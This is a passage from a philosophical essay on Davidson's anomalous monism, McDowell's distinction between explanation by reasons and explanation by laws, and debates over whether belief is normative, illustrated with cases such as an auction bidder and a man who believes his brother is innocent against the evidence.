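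Patrick Suppes, who had once run experiments on decision making with Davidson, doubted that physics and psychology differ in the way the argument requires. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, objected that physicists also study open systems, rely on statistical laws and use holistic theories. He added that psychologists have serious statistical laws of their own. In one model, a child learning a mathematical concept guesses correctly with probability p until the concept is learned, and answers correctly ever after. Each trial brings a probability c of learning it. The probability of a correct answer on trial n is then

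1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, this gives 50 per cent on the first trial and about 80 per cent on the fifth. Davidson could reply that the law is not strict, because a fever would change the figures and the model does not account for fevers. Still, the example shows how precise psychology can be without a strict law.

Other philosophers have tried to supply the missing step from rationality to the absence of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines several attempts and finds a gap in each.

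In Jaegwon Kim's version of the argument, M₁ is the state of believing that p and that if p then q, and M₂ is the state of believing that q. Kim takes Davidson to hold that M₁ → M₂ is a necessary truth, since we would not attribute the first two beliefs to someone without the third. Suppose laws tied each state to a physical one, P₁ ↔ M₁ and P₂ ↔ M₂. A physical law P₁ → P₂ would then entail and explain M₁ → M₂. But physical laws could have been otherwise, so M₁ → M₂, a principle of rationality, would hold only because physics happens to be as it is. Kim rejects laws linking the mental to the physical to avoid this result.

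Kim's argument treats M₁ → M₂ as a strict law, but Davidson denies that there are strict laws of the mental. The woman who set off on a Sunday for a shop she believed shut on Sundays is a counterexample to such a law. If Kim replies that his principle is a norm, which holds even when people violate it, then it no longer describes which beliefs people actually have, and a physical law about what actually happens could not entail it. The argument needs a principle that is both a norm and an exceptionless description, and Davidson's view does not provide one.

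McDowell's idea of rationality covers more than deduction. Reasonable people also weigh all their evidence and act on everything that bears on a decision, and McDowell thinks nobody can write down complete rules for doing so. We may always turn out to be wrong about what reason requires, as we sometimes realise when we struggle to understand someone else. If we cannot codify rationality, he argues, we cannot match it with physical conditions either. Davidson did not think the standards were so elusive, and in his account they stay fixed while the evidence keeps changing. The larger difficulty is that McDowell's premise concerns what people *ought* to think, whereas a psychophysical law would state what they *will* think. People are often unreasonable, so what they will think might follow a rule even if what they ought to think does not.

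William Child starts from everyday explanations. We know that people who want a drink usually get one, but that countless details of the situation can make a difference. Child argues that these details are too many and too various to fit into a strict law. But the same seems true of lighting a match, since a strict law about matches would have to allow for damp, wind, the supply of oxygen and much else. Child doesn't explain why a law of physics can allow for such complications when a law about belief cannot.

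In later work Davidson relied instead on the idea that mental concepts are causal. A footprint is a mark made by a foot, so calling something a footprint says something about its cause. Davidson held that beliefs and desires are similar, since we identify them partly by their causes and effects. He claimed that such concepts cannot appear in strict laws, because when we use them we pick out one cause from many according to our interests, while a strict law has to include everything relevant. He never properly argued for this claim. If it is true, it probably applies to most concepts outside basic physics, so beliefs would be excluded from strict laws for the same reason as footprints, and not because of any connection with rationality.

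So Davidson's third principle may well be true, but nobody has shown that it is true *because* belief is normative. Exceptionless laws are hard to find outside physics. If biology has none either, we can learn little about reasons from the lack of such laws in psychology.

### An artificial man

In "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson asked how much psychology we would learn from a complete physical account of a person. He imagined that scientists understand the brain perfectly and have built a man, called Art, from water and other common materials. Art has the inner structure of a human being and moves, talks and grimaces like one. His makers can explain each of his movements in physical terms.

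Davidson concluded that Art's builders would know much less about his mind than we might expect. To find out whether Art believes that Beethoven died in Vienna, they would have to watch what he does, or calculate what he will do, and interpret it as they would a man's conduct. Building him with circuits of the kind that engineers use to process information would not entitle them to a shortcut, because what counts as information for the engineers need not be information for Art. Whether it is depends on how his behaviour as a whole makes sense.

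Even if the scientists discover exactly which patterns of light cause Art to say "That's a whale", they still don't know what he means by it. Whether he would take it back on learning that the animal was not a mammal depends on what he means by "mammal". If the whale looked tiny, what he said might depend on whether he believed he was looking through the wrong end of a telescope. Davidson thought that such cases show why no fixed part of Art's brain could be the criterion for applying the word. By taking Art apart, the scientists could work out what he would do in any fully specified situation without setting up experiments, but they would still have to interpret the results.

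Davidson rejected some easier arguments for the same conclusion, on the grounds that a concept can cover many different cases and still be physical. An object can acquire a positive charge in endlessly many ways, for example, and that is a physical event. So the fact that a man can greet a woman by bowing, winking or whistling does not show that greeting cannot be a physical kind, as philosophers often inferred. The fact that the same gesture means yes in Austria and no in Greece does not show this either, since Austria and Greece are physically different places.

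Davidson also allowed that what is inside Art matters to some extent. If we opened Art up and found a radio receiver through which another person was controlling his movements, we would stop attributing thoughts to Art. "Any important difference under the skin might make us hesitate", Davidson wrote. He expected brain research to teach us a great deal about perception, learning and memory, but to bear indirectly on the higher cognitive functions. Despite his objections, Suppes agreed with the essay's conclusion that psychology does not reduce to the physical sciences in any important sense.

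### What the thesis rules out and what it allows

If anomalous monism is true, scientists could not discover an exceptionless law that links a kind of belief with a kind of physical state. They also could not discover that believing it will rain is a certain pattern of neural firing, in the way that light is electromagnetic radiation. A neuroscientist who looks for such a pattern and fails has found what Davidson would predict, so her failure is no evidence against beliefs. This answers part of Churchland's complaint that folk psychology does not fit the sciences. However, an eliminativist may reply that we should reject whatever cannot be reduced, and will not grant Davidson's opening premise that there are mental events.

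Anomalous monism implies token identities. It is also compatible with supervenience, the dependence of the mental on the physical, under which there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Davidson understood "physical" broadly here. A man who goes to the opera may keep a promise on one night and not on another, though his body and intentions are the same on both, because of something that happened earlier. Two systems that are alike in every physical respect, including their surroundings and history, must be alike in what they believe.

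Some critics think that supervenience conflicts with Davidson's denial of strict psychophysical laws. If everything with exactly these physical properties is a belief that it will rain, that seems to be a strict psychophysical law. One defence is that the physical description would be so detailed that no second case would ever fit it, but this is probably true of any strict law. Davidson suggested in 1993 that the mental depends on the physical only other things being equal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that would make his position consistent, though it is unclear whether such a loose connection is strong enough to satisfy a materialist. Even if the critics are right, the law would have to include the whole physical situation, so a researcher could not derive it from a few thousand activations.

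Anomalous monism also permits rough correlations, even very good ones. Suppose a team wants to know when a medical language model believes that a patient has pneumonia. Interpreters study the model's diagnoses, the treatments it recommends and the bets it accepts, and decide in each case whether it has the belief. The team then trains a probe on the model's activations. On new cases, the probe is right 95% of the time when the model has the belief and 95% of the time when it lacks it. Anomalous monism is compatible with this result, and even with a perfect score. Davidson would deny only that the team had found a law, or that they could go on adding physical conditions until no exception was possible.

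Such a probe could overturn a particular attribution. Suppose a doctor has seen a few of the model's answers and is 90 per cent confident that it believes the patient has pneumonia, but the probe indicates that it does not. In 1,000 such cases, the model would have the belief in 900, and the probe would wrongly read negative in 45 of those. The model would lack the belief in the other 100, and the probe would correctly read negative in 95. So 95 of the 140 negative readings, or about 68 per cent, would be correct. The doctor should now think that the model probably lacks the belief, and anomalous monism gives her no reason to ignore the reading.

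Davidson's view implies that the probe has authority only because the team checked it against verdicts that the interpreters reached by making sense of the model's conduct as a whole. If a full interpretation and the probe disagree about a case, Davidson would say that the probe is wrong, as it is in five cases out of a hundred. Anomalous monism protects the concept of belief from replacement by a physical concept, but physical evidence can still count for or against any single claim about what someone believes.

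### Whether beliefs still have any work to do

Many critics say that Davidson is committed to epiphenomenalism, the view that the mental makes no difference to what happens. If every event has physical properties, and strict physical laws explain what it causes, then it seems not to matter that the event was also a decision or a belief. Kim develops this objection as a problem of exclusion, arguing that one sufficient explanation leaves no room for a second, independent one. An eliminativist would welcome this result, because mental properties would be easy to give up if they did nothing.

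Davidson's first reply is that events, rather than their properties, are causes, so the decision that moved the sailor's arm moved it however we describe it. Davidson had argued since 1963 that reasons explain actions only if they cause them, so he could hardly hold that mental events cause nothing. But the critics can still ask why an explanation should mention the decision if physics can already explain why the arm moved.

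Davidson pointed out that explanations by reasons have their own, looser laws and answer a different question from physical explanations. Suppose a woman waves to a friend. A physiologist can explain why her hand moved by describing her brain activity and muscle contractions. But if we ask her why she waved and she gives us that description, we will think she has misunderstood us. We wanted to know what she saw in waving, and the answer is that she wanted to greet her friend.

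The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this line of defence promising, and the defence gives beliefs and desires an explanatory role that physiology cannot fill. It works best when we want to explain an action. It is less clear how it applies when a thought explains something else, as when worry causes physical stress or the expectation of relief makes a pain go away. Nobody has a reason for being in such a state, so we cannot explain the state by showing that it was reasonable, and the physical explanation seems to compete with the mental one.

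## McDowell's distinction between explaining by reasons and explaining by laws

Davidson held that explanations by reasons and physical explanations answer different questions. McDowell bases his defence of belief on that difference, and relies much less than Davidson did on the limits of what strict laws can cover. He thinks we understand people in one way and falling stones in another, and that scientists could succeed completely at the second kind of understanding without undermining the first.

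### Sellars's space of reasons

Sellars introduced the phrase "space of reasons" in a remark about knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He thought that to say a woman knows her train leaves at noon is to credit her with being able to justify saying so, perhaps because she has read the timetable. A psychologist could record everything that happened in her as she spoke without saying whether she was entitled to say it. Sellars called facts about what people know "epistemic" and contrasted them with "natural" facts. He thought that trying to analyse epistemic facts entirely in terms of natural ones would repeat the mistake that some philosophers find in attempts to define moral goodness in natural terms.

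Eliminativism denies that there are any beliefs, justified or not, so a claim about knowledge alone would do little against it. But McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, points out that Sellars used "epistemic" to cover much more than knowledge. Sellars counted it as an epistemic fact that something looks red to someone, although a thing can look red to a person who does not know that it is red. He also described the expression "thinking of a celestial city" as having an epistemic character, which he equated with intentionality, the property of being about something. McDowell concludes that for Sellars all thought with content belongs in the space of reasons.

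The American philosopher Richard Rorty had read Sellars more narrowly. He took Sellars's point to be that a claim to knowledge is acceptable if it wins the argument, and that nobody can predict from a special science which claims will win. McDowell replies that this cannot be the whole point, because someone who merely thinks of a celestial city has made no claim to argue over.

McDowell corrects Sellars in one respect. Sellars wrote that when we call a state knowledge, we are not giving an empirical description of it. McDowell sees no good reason to deny that we are describing the woman when we say she knows when her train leaves, because we can learn this by observation and Sellars himself spoke of epistemic *facts*.

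### Two ways of making an action intelligible

Suppose Ruth is at an auction and raises her arm when the price of a clock reaches £40. She wants the clock, thinks it is worth £100 and has decided to pay up to £60. She also knows that people bid by raising an arm. Given all this, raising her arm is the sensible thing to do, and once we see that, we understand why she did it.

A physiologist can explain the same movement differently. Neurons in Ruth's motor cortex fired, signals travelled down her spinal cord and along the nerves to her shoulder, and the muscles there contracted. This explains the movement because muscles generally contract when they receive such signals.

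Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, quotes McDowell's original statement of the distinction. We explain something by reasons when we show that it is, or comes close to being, as it rationally ought to be, and by laws when we show that it is an instance of how things generally tend to happen. The "ought" does not imply moral approval, since a burglar who wears gloves is also doing what makes sense given his aims. "Comes close" allows for people who reason imperfectly.

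We can explain beliefs and desires by reasons too. Ruth thinks the clock is worth £100 because she saw a similar one sell for that much last month. If the clock turns out to be a reproduction, she has made a mistake, and we can ask whether she should have looked more carefully, but no such question arises about the contraction of her muscles.

Churchland treats beliefs and brain states as rival explanations of the same thing, as demons and diseases once were. In McDowell's view, they explain different things. Neuroscientists could explain every movement of Ruth's arm without showing that her bid was sensible, so their success would not be evidence that she lacked the beliefs that made it sensible. McDowell also follows Davidson in thinking that the pattern we look for when we explain by reasons is too unusual for anyone to define "belief" in terms we don't use to find that pattern. He gives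 too little support for this claim beyond his contested argument that nobody can codify rationality.

In his 1994 book *Mind and World*, McDowell wrote as if everything we understand must fall either under a law or in the space of reasons. He later withdrew this, holding that laws of nature are only a vivid example of what contrasts with the space of reasons. Biologists, for instance, may understand living things in a way that is neither like mechanics nor an explanation by reasons.

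Macdonald thinks biology causes more trouble than this concession allows. Biologists explain hearts by their function. Animals have hearts now because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. This explanation relies on a history rather than a law, and it implies a standard, since a heart that cannot pump is defective. So natural scientists already work with norms of a kind, and Macdonald suggests they could come to treat mental states as having functions in the same general sense, without having to match each belief with a biological property they had already identified.

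Macdonald expects McDowell to answer that the norms of reason are of a different kind, and McDowell's account of reasons explains how. A heart can meet or fall short of its standard, but it cannot consider it. Ruth can stop and ask whether the low price is a good reason to bid, and McDowell counts a creature as occupying the space of reasons, strictly speaking, only if it can respond to reasons *as* reasons in this way. This ability distinguishes Ruth from a heart, but it doesn't show that biologists could never explain how she came to have it. Such an explanation would not be a reason to deny that she has the ability.

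### Rorty's objection

Rorty wished that Davidson had never claimed that the mental is irreducible in a special way. Concepts in other fields also depend on one another and resist translation into physics, and nobody finds that mysterious. But if philosophers say that the mind is irreducible in a way that nothing else is, it begins to look strange and cut off from the rest of the world. They then feel obliged to explain how it connects with the body and how it can know anything outside itself. Rorty wanted to be rid of these puzzles, and he thought that Davidson did too.

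Rorty advised discarding the distinction, but McDowell replied in 1998 that we need it to understand where the puzzles came from. People once read nature as a text with a meaning, and modern science matured partly by giving this up. The concepts we use to make sense of people then came to seem special, but at first nobody saw clearly why. On a reading that McDowell takes from Gilbert Ryle, Descartes assumed that thoughts were a special part of what scientists study. He wanted the relation between a reason and a conclusion to be something like the relation between a cause and its effect. No material mechanism could do this, so he posited an immaterial one. According to McDowell, Descartes mistook a difference between two ways of understanding for a difference between two kinds of mechanism, and we can't explain that mistake if we discard the distinction.

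The reply shows that someone can accept that the mental is irreducible in a special way without becoming a dualist. Its historical account is only a sketch, and the reply leaves open how the same movement of Ruth's arm can have two explanations.

*Rorty as Refined by Ramberg* (Rydenfelt, 2026) describes how Bjørn Ramberg, another defender of Davidson, recast the issue as a choice between vocabularies, while granting that this alone did little to answer Rorty's worry. Ramberg further argued that we cannot opt out of the vocabulary of belief and desire, because people can use any vocabulary, including that of physics, only if they treat one another as following norms. Rorty eventually accepted this argument. An eliminativist could accept it too, and add that a way of talking may be false even if people cannot give it up.

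Valencia (2025), in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World*, explains that Sellars thought norms were irreducible within the space of reasons but still hoped to ground them in the causal world that science describes, which he took to be more fundamental. McDowell sees no need for such grounding because he does not think that natural science covers everything natural. Valencia finds a stalemate here about whether philosophers need to explain how reasons fit into the scientific picture. An eliminativist will agree with Sellars that they do and say that nobody has yet explained it.

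### Where McDowell departs from Davidson

Davidson accepted from Quine that more than one interpretation of a speaker may fit all the evidence. McDowell is wary of this because Quine had concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which one is correct. If so, physicists would seem to find out how things are while interpreters do something else, and beliefs would seem less real than electrons. McDowell insists that making sense of people is also finding out how things are. If Ruth's friend says that she bid because she thought the clock was a bargain, the friend has stated a fact or got it wrong.

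McDowell's discussion of meaning suggests that a statement can both report a fact and carry an "ought". The statement that "Londres" stands for London reports a relation between a word and a city, but it also helps to settle when a speaker who uses the word has said something correct. McDowell argues, against Rorty, that descriptions of what words mean cannot be separated from norms for using them.

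This describes the sort of facts interpreters discover, but it does not help them choose between interpretations that fit equally well, like the two that fitted all of Karla's preferences. If there is a fact about which kind of snow she expects more, McDowell needs to say what could make one assignment correct, or argue that a fuller understanding of her would always rule one out.

McDowell also rejects the principle that causes require strict laws. In 1985 he suggested that it was a "fourth dogma" of empiricism, after two that Quine had attacked and a third that Davidson had, the division between our concepts and a raw experience to which we apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Issues* reconstructs the charge that Davidson is inconsistent as follows. David Hume held that we never perceive one event causing another, only one following another, so we need a regularity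 to tell causes from coincidences. That argument assumes that the idea of a cause is no part of what we experience, and so relies on the division that Davidson rejected. The encyclopedia replies that Davidson's own argument for the principle does not use Hume's premise. The charge therefore looks weak, but McDowell can still decline to accept a principle that Davidson never fully justified.

Davidson's argument that mental events are physical events depends on the premise that strict laws cover all causal relations. McDowell agrees that reasons cause actions, but he rejects both this premise and Davidson's conclusion. He therefore has to explain in some other way how Ruth's decision and her neurons can both account for her arm going up.

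*Triangular Normativity* (Lynch, 2017) describes how Davidson and McDowell also disagree about perception. Davidson thought that a sensation can cause a belief but cannot justify it, because only something with propositional content can justify anything. McDowell accepts that premise but concludes that experience has such content. On his view, when Ruth sees that the clock has stopped, her experience has the content *that it has stopped*, which gives her a reason to believe it. Lynch objects that although a belief is correct or incorrect depending on how the world is, it doesn't follow that the world must justify the belief through experience. The norms of belief might come from something else, such as communication between speakers. But Lynch then argues that communication cannot supply these norms, and ends up close to McDowell. If McDowell is right, seeing the clock is both a natural event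 and a step in the space of reasons, so his two kinds of understanding do not apply to separate parts of the world.

### When a mechanism displaces a reason

At a colloquium in Münster in 1999, Sean Greenberg and Marcus Willaschek put a general form of the worry about competition to McDowell, asking how people can think and act freely if nature is governed by law. McDowell (2000), in *Reason and Nature*, answered with Davidson's point that an event conforms to a law only under some description, and added that some natural events also have another kind of description, which shows them to be responses to reasons. But he admitted that this might not be enough. If every action also falls under a law, we can still ask how it could be free. If some actions fall under none, we need to know how they are related to the machinery underlying thought and action, which is very plausibly governed by laws.

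The two kinds of explanation can compete in particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* notes that the same movement of a hand may be a wave, or a mere twitch that happens to the person. Suppose Ruth has every reason to bid for the clock at £40, but before she can, a spasm in her shoulder throws her arm up. If her friend says she raised it because the clock was a bargain, a neurologist who had been recording her nerves could show that the friend is wrong.

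McDowell could reply that there was no action here for the friend to explain. That is true, but it was the neurologist who discovered it. When we say that Ruth raised her arm for a reason, we imply that the reason affected what her arm did, and someone who studies the mechanism can discover that it didn't.

Most physiological explanations do not displace reasons. When Ruth bids in the ordinary way, the signals to her muscles depend on what she thinks. If the price had been £70, she would have kept her arm down and the signals would not have occurred. The spasm, however, would have raised her arm at any price. As a rough test, a mechanism displaces a reason if it would have produced the movement whatever the person had thought.

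The test is only rough. Suppose the low price excites Ruth so much that her arm jerks up before she has decided anything. At £70 she would not have been excited and her arm would not have jerked, so her thoughts made a difference, but she did not bid. Cases like this show why Davidson required that reasons cause an action "in the right way", though he never managed to say in general what the right way is.

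A drug, rather than a reason, can explain the desire behind an action. Suppose a new medicine makes Ruth reckless and she bids £300 for the clock. She still raises her arm because she wants it. When her friend asks why she wants it so much, she says that it reminds her of her grandmother's. But if she would have bid just as wildly for a toaster, the medicine, rather than the clock's resemblance to her grandmother's, explains the strength of her desire. Now suppose instead that coffee wakes her up enough to notice that the clock is a reproduction, and she stops bidding. The coffee also changed what she did, but she stopped *because* the clock was a reproduction, which the coffee helped her to see.

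So explanations by reasons and by mechanism can compete. McDowell's defence needs only the claim that a complete account of the mechanism does not by itself discredit the reasons, and the cases support that. Eliminativists can reply with Churchland's example of the wind, whose supposed anger did not survive as a second, equally good explanation of the weather. But people respond to considerations in a way the wind does not. Ruth stops bidding at £60, and people leave a building when they learn that it is on fire. To dismiss reasons as we dismissed the wind's anger, neuroscientists would have to show that this dependence on reasons is an illusion, which takes much more than showing that neurons produce it.

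## Whether norms make a state a belief or only grade it

Martin believes that his brother Paul did not steal from the family firm, although bank records, altered invoices and two witnesses implicate Paul. Martin has gone through this evidence and admits that it points to Paul's guilt, but he says he still believes Paul is innocent. He lends Paul money and lets him keep his keys to the office. Most people would say that Martin believes something he ought not to believe. Anyone who defends belief as a normative notion has to explain what that "ought" has to do with Martin's having a belief at all.

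On the constitutive reading, Martin's state is a belief partly because certain norms apply to it, such as the norm that one should believe only what is true. On the evaluative reading, other facts make it a belief, perhaps facts about its causes and effects, and we then use the norms to judge it good or bad. In *The Unruly Mind*, Schnurr (2017) compares a football player's being offside, which depends partly on the rules, with an object's temperature, which doesn't depend on any rules. Schnurr thinks belief is more like temperature. She still holds that norms of belief impose real obligations that nobody can opt out of, so a philosopher can reject the constitutive reading and still hold Martin to those norms.

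The evaluative reading offers no protection against eliminativism, because a standard can exist without anything to apply to. If scientists found that nothing in people has the causes and effects of a belief, there would be nothing to grade. On the constitutive reading, facts about causes and effects are only part of what makes a state a belief, so scientists who studied only those facts could not settle whether people have beliefs.

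That protection depends on there being norms of the right kind. McHugh and Whiting's *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief* discusses error theorists, who hold that people's normative judgements are beliefs and that all of them are false, because there are no normative facts. If having beliefs requires norms, the error theorist must conclude that there are no beliefs, including the false ones the theory is about. Bart Streumer has tried to rescue the theory with "quasi-beliefs", which resemble beliefs but do not depend on norms. An eliminativist could accept that people have only quasi-beliefs, and would then be relying on the constitutive reading to conclude that there are no beliefs.

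McHugh and Whiting also distinguish being subject to a norm from satisfying it. A speeding driver, for example, is still subject to the speed limit. They define normativism about belief as the claim that beliefs are by nature subject to norms. Martin's belief can meet that condition even though it violates the norm of evidence. Davidson instead required that a believer's attitudes largely satisfy the norms.

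### Norms that fix content and norms that follow from it

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, two leading critics of normativism, further distinguish *content-determining* from *content-engendered* norms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009). Content-determining norms help give a state its content. If there are such norms, Martin's state is about Paul's innocence partly because of rules about, for instance, what should count as evidence for it and what he should infer from it. Content-engendered norms follow from the content a state already has. Martin's state is a belief that Paul is innocent, whatever makes it so, and because it has that content, he ought to hold it only if Paul is innocent.

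Norms that determine content and norms that follow from it are both supposed to be essential to content, but only the first kind would be much of a defence against eliminativism. Norms of the second kind apply only where there is content, and they leave open what produces it. If content required a certain kind of brain state, and neuroscientists found that nobody had brain states of that kind, there would be no content for norms to follow from.

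In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, the British philosopher David Papineau (2013) also considers the suggestion that a norm might fix the attitude instead of the content. On this view, Martin's state is a belief rather than a hope because it ought not to be false, whereas people can properly hope for things that turn out not to be so. This would explain only how believing differs from other attitudes, taking the content for granted.

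### Yoo on Davidson's "normative element"

Davidson wrote of an "irreducibly normative element" in every attribution of an attitude, but never said exactly what it was. Julie Yoo, in *The Normativity of Intentionality*, finds four strands in his remarks. She first sets aside a reading that Davidson rejected, that attributing a belief to someone means praising or blaming them. We can report neutrally that Martin thinks Paul is innocent, and the report is true or false like any other. The normative element must also be essential to thought and absent from physics.

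One way to understand the claim that belief is normative is through *evaluability*. Thoughts can, by their nature, be justified or unjustified, valid or invalid. As Yoo points out, this doesn't distinguish them from clocks, livers and table settings, which we also evaluate. Another way is through *use*, since interpreters apply norms of reasoning to advise and criticise other people and to correct themselves. But this is a fact about interpreters, and it doesn't show what a belief is.

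The *individuation* strand goes further. Davidson's example is a woman who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu. She should then believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure she does, we are probably wrong to take one of her remarks to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu. Davidson held this because he thought that a belief is largely identified by its logical relations to other beliefs, so that changing those relations makes it a different belief. His argument does not rest on people seldom contradicting themselves. Yoo's last strand, *reflexivity*, is Davidson's point that interpreters, unlike physicists, must find their subjects rational by the interpreters' own standards.

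Yoo argues that the four strands support one another. Individuation matters most here because it is the only strand that concerns what makes a thought the thought it is. Davidson's example shows that logical relations help to identify beliefs. But "east of" and "west of" are logically related whether or not anybody ought to think anything, a point behind Churchland's comparison with the gas law. Showing that an "ought" also helps to identify beliefs therefore takes a further argument.

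### From "correct" to "ought"

The best-known argument for an "ought" starts from correctness:

1. The belief that p is correct if and only if p.
2. If a belief is correct, one ought to hold it, and if it is incorrect, one ought not to.
3. So one ought to believe that p if p, and ought not to if not.

Glüer and Wikforss accept the first step and reject the second. They say that "correct" has a normative use, but that here it may only sort beliefs into true and false, which does not imply that anyone ought to do anything.

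The conclusion also asks too much, since it requires everyone to believe every truth, including the number of leaves on each tree. Philosophers have had trouble finding a better version. Write Bp for "you believe that p", O for "you ought to make it the case that" and P for "you may make it the case that". A common formulation of the truth norm is

O(Bp) ↔ p.

It still requires omniscience. And if p is false, it yields only ¬O(Bp), that you are not obliged to believe p, which leaves you free to believe it. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi pressed both points. Daniel Whiting replied by changing "ought" to "may":

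P(Bp) ↔ p.

On this version of the norm, nobody has to believe every truth, but if p is false, you ought not to believe it, or O(¬Bp). For example, if Paul is guilty, Martin ought not to believe that Paul is innocent. Papineau grants that this makes sense as a norm but asks why we should accept it.

Even if a truth norm necessarily applied to belief, that would not establish the constitutive reading. McHugh and Whiting compare such a norm to the view that we ought to promote whatever is pleasant. If that view is true, it is presumably necessarily true, but it does not make pleasure a normative state, because the norm could apply to every possible pleasure without being part of what pleasure is.

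Jarvis, in *Norms of Intentionality*, defends the constitutive reading with an example. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets some streets wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing some of the same streets. By coincidence, the two sheets are identical, molecule for molecule. Where they differ from the actual city, Joe has made a mistake and José has not, because a map is supposed to match the city, while the city is supposed to be changed to match a plan. Jarvis thinks that beliefs resemble maps and desires resemble plans, in that each has a purpose that fixes both what kind of state it is and what it is about. Human thoughts mostly do not get their purposes from a designer's intentions, though Jarvis mentions artificial intelligence as a possible exception.

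The story shows that a standard can help make something the kind of thing it is, but it is less clear that such a standard amounts to an "ought". Papineau also explains belief by its purpose, which he attributes to natural selection, and denies that anything follows about what people should do. Selection has given us hormones that make us aggressive in competition, but it doesn't follow that we should be aggressive. McHugh and Whiting note that a nuclear bomb can be good, in the sense that it does well what bombs are for, without giving anybody a reason to acquire one.

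### Regress and idleness

Suppose that norms do fix the contents of beliefs. Glüer and Wikforss ask how the norms come to apply to a particular person. The traditional answer is that she follows them, and they argue that this leads to a regress:

1. To have a belief with a certain content, she must follow a rule.
2. To follow a rule, rather than merely behave as it happens to require, she must accept it or intend to comply.
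3. Accepting and intending are themselves states with content.
4. So she must already be following another rule, and to follow that one she needs a further state with content, without end.

To stop the regress, a normativist can drop the second step and say that the rule is implicit in what the believer does. But then following a rule is hard to distinguish from merely behaving regularly. Quine warned in 1935 that a rule of this sort explains nothing and becomes "an idle label".

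The truth norm has a related difficulty. To follow it, Martin must find out whether Paul is innocent. Once he has a view about that, he already has the belief, so the norm can't guide him in forming it. Worse, whatever view he has reached will seem to him to satisfy the norm. Papineau thinks someone who wants to avoid error can get around this by following other rules, such as consulting experts, without first settling the question. That explains how norms can guide people who already have beliefs, but it doesn't stop the regress.

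Ulf Hlobil answered in 2015 that a norm can apply to people who do not follow it. A country's laws bind citizens who have never accepted them. An ice hockey player who deliberately jabs an opponent with his stick is not following the rule against spearing, but he is still playing hockey, and the referee penalises him because the rule applies to him. *Meaning Still Not Normative* (2020), which opposes normativism, describes how Hlobil and Matthias Kiesselbach separately developed the idea. On their view, to call meaning normative is to say that others can appropriately assess what a speaker does, whether or not the norms guide the speaker's deliberation. If we say the same of belief, the believer does not need to accept a rule first, so the regress does not start.

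Glüer and Wikforss concede that content-determining norms might be viable if they can apply independently of what thinkers accept. The source of the norms' authority would still need explaining. If "appropriately assessable" means only that somebody could compare a belief with a standard, then livers are assessable too. If it means that the believer really is answerable to the standard, Hlobil needs to say why. The appeal to laws and games does not explain this by itself, because people enact laws and a league makes the rules of hockey.

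### A norm that nobody can break

Glüer and Wikforss have another argument, aimed more directly at Davidson. People can break a genuine prescription, since there is little point in telling anyone to do what they cannot fail to do. Suppose that logical relations make a belief what it is. Then a woman who saw no connection between Tahiti's being east of Honolulu and Honolulu's being west of Tahiti would lack the belief that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, so she would not have broken a rule about it. Garcia Carpintero quotes their general conclusion that states which are "internally related cannot stand in normative relations". An internal relation is one that a thing could not lose and still be the same thing.

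Davidson asked only that people be *largely* coherent. The objection would be decisive if every logical relation were essential to a belief, because then nobody could ever be inconsistent. But a hockey player can break any one of the rules and still be playing, though someone who ignored all of them would not be playing hockey. Similarly, Martin can break the norm of evidence about Paul and still have beliefs, as long as he isn't like that about everything. Since each norm can be broken, each can be a genuine norm.

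This reply saves the separate norms but not the requirement that people largely satisfy them. Nobody can have beliefs without meeting that requirement, so by Glüer and Wikforss's test it is a condition for having beliefs rather than a norm, much as having three sides is a condition for being a triangle.

### Papineau's account of what we ought to believe

Papineau accepts that there are things we ought to believe. Doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, and a football fan has a personal reason to get the fixture list right. But he thinks these requirements come from ordinary moral and personal values. They don't show that belief has a special kind of normativity, just as the moral duty to drive carefully doesn't show that driving has one.

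Papineau argues that there may be nothing wrong with a false belief that harms nobody, against the obvious objection that it is still a mistake. He imagines a man, John, who has an untreatable cancer, feels well, and never takes the test that would reveal it. John's false belief that he is healthy spares him misery and harms nobody, and Papineau says he has done nothing wrong. We can still call the belief unjustified, just as we can call a chess move weak. But it does not follow that you ought to play the best move if you do not care about winning and winning would upset your opponent. Anyone who thinks John has a further duty to the truth must also say how to weigh it against his peace of mind, and Papineau sees no sensible way to do so.

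Papineau grants the constitutive reading and asks what follows. Even if nobody counts as a believer without being sensitive to a norm of truth, we can imagine people who lack this sensitivity but have states that perception causes and that guide action, just as our beliefs do. Papineau calls them "schmelievers". Their practice differs from ours, but that alone does not mean they are doing anything wrong. Perhaps humans cannot help matching their beliefs to their evidence, but this does not show that they ought to, since they also cannot help blinking when they would win a bet by keeping their eyes open.

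The schmelievers are also a problem for using the constitutive reading against eliminativism. If a believer must be sensitive to a norm, then whether humans are believers or schmelievers is a question about human psychology, and Papineau has no firm view about the answer. Psychologists could in principle discover that we are all schmelievers, so a defence meant to show that belief cannot be refuted would instead identify a way to refute it.

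McHugh and Whiting describe two considerations on the other side. The first is that norms of evidence seem to apply even to people who don't care about the truth. A bad forecast is a reason not to believe that tomorrow will be fine, even for someone with no interest in the weather. The second, from Nishi Shah, is that when we deliberate about whether to believe something, we immediately ask whether it is true, and we cannot treat the comfort of believing it as a reason. Shah thinks this is because the concept of belief includes a norm of truth. But people knowingly break norms they accept, as when they tell a kind lie, so accepting a norm would not explain why we *cannot* reason from comfort to belief.

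### What to say about Martin

Martin is a problem for anyone who thinks that believers must follow the norm of evidence, because he has a belief and isn't following it. A defender can say he is at least sensitive to the norm, since he admits that the evidence is against his belief, and nobody would think to make such an admission about a mere hope. But suppose Martin's sister Clare is just as sure of Paul's innocence and trusts him with as much money, but only shrugs when someone mentions the bank records. It would be strange to conclude that Martin believes Paul is innocent and Clare doesn't.

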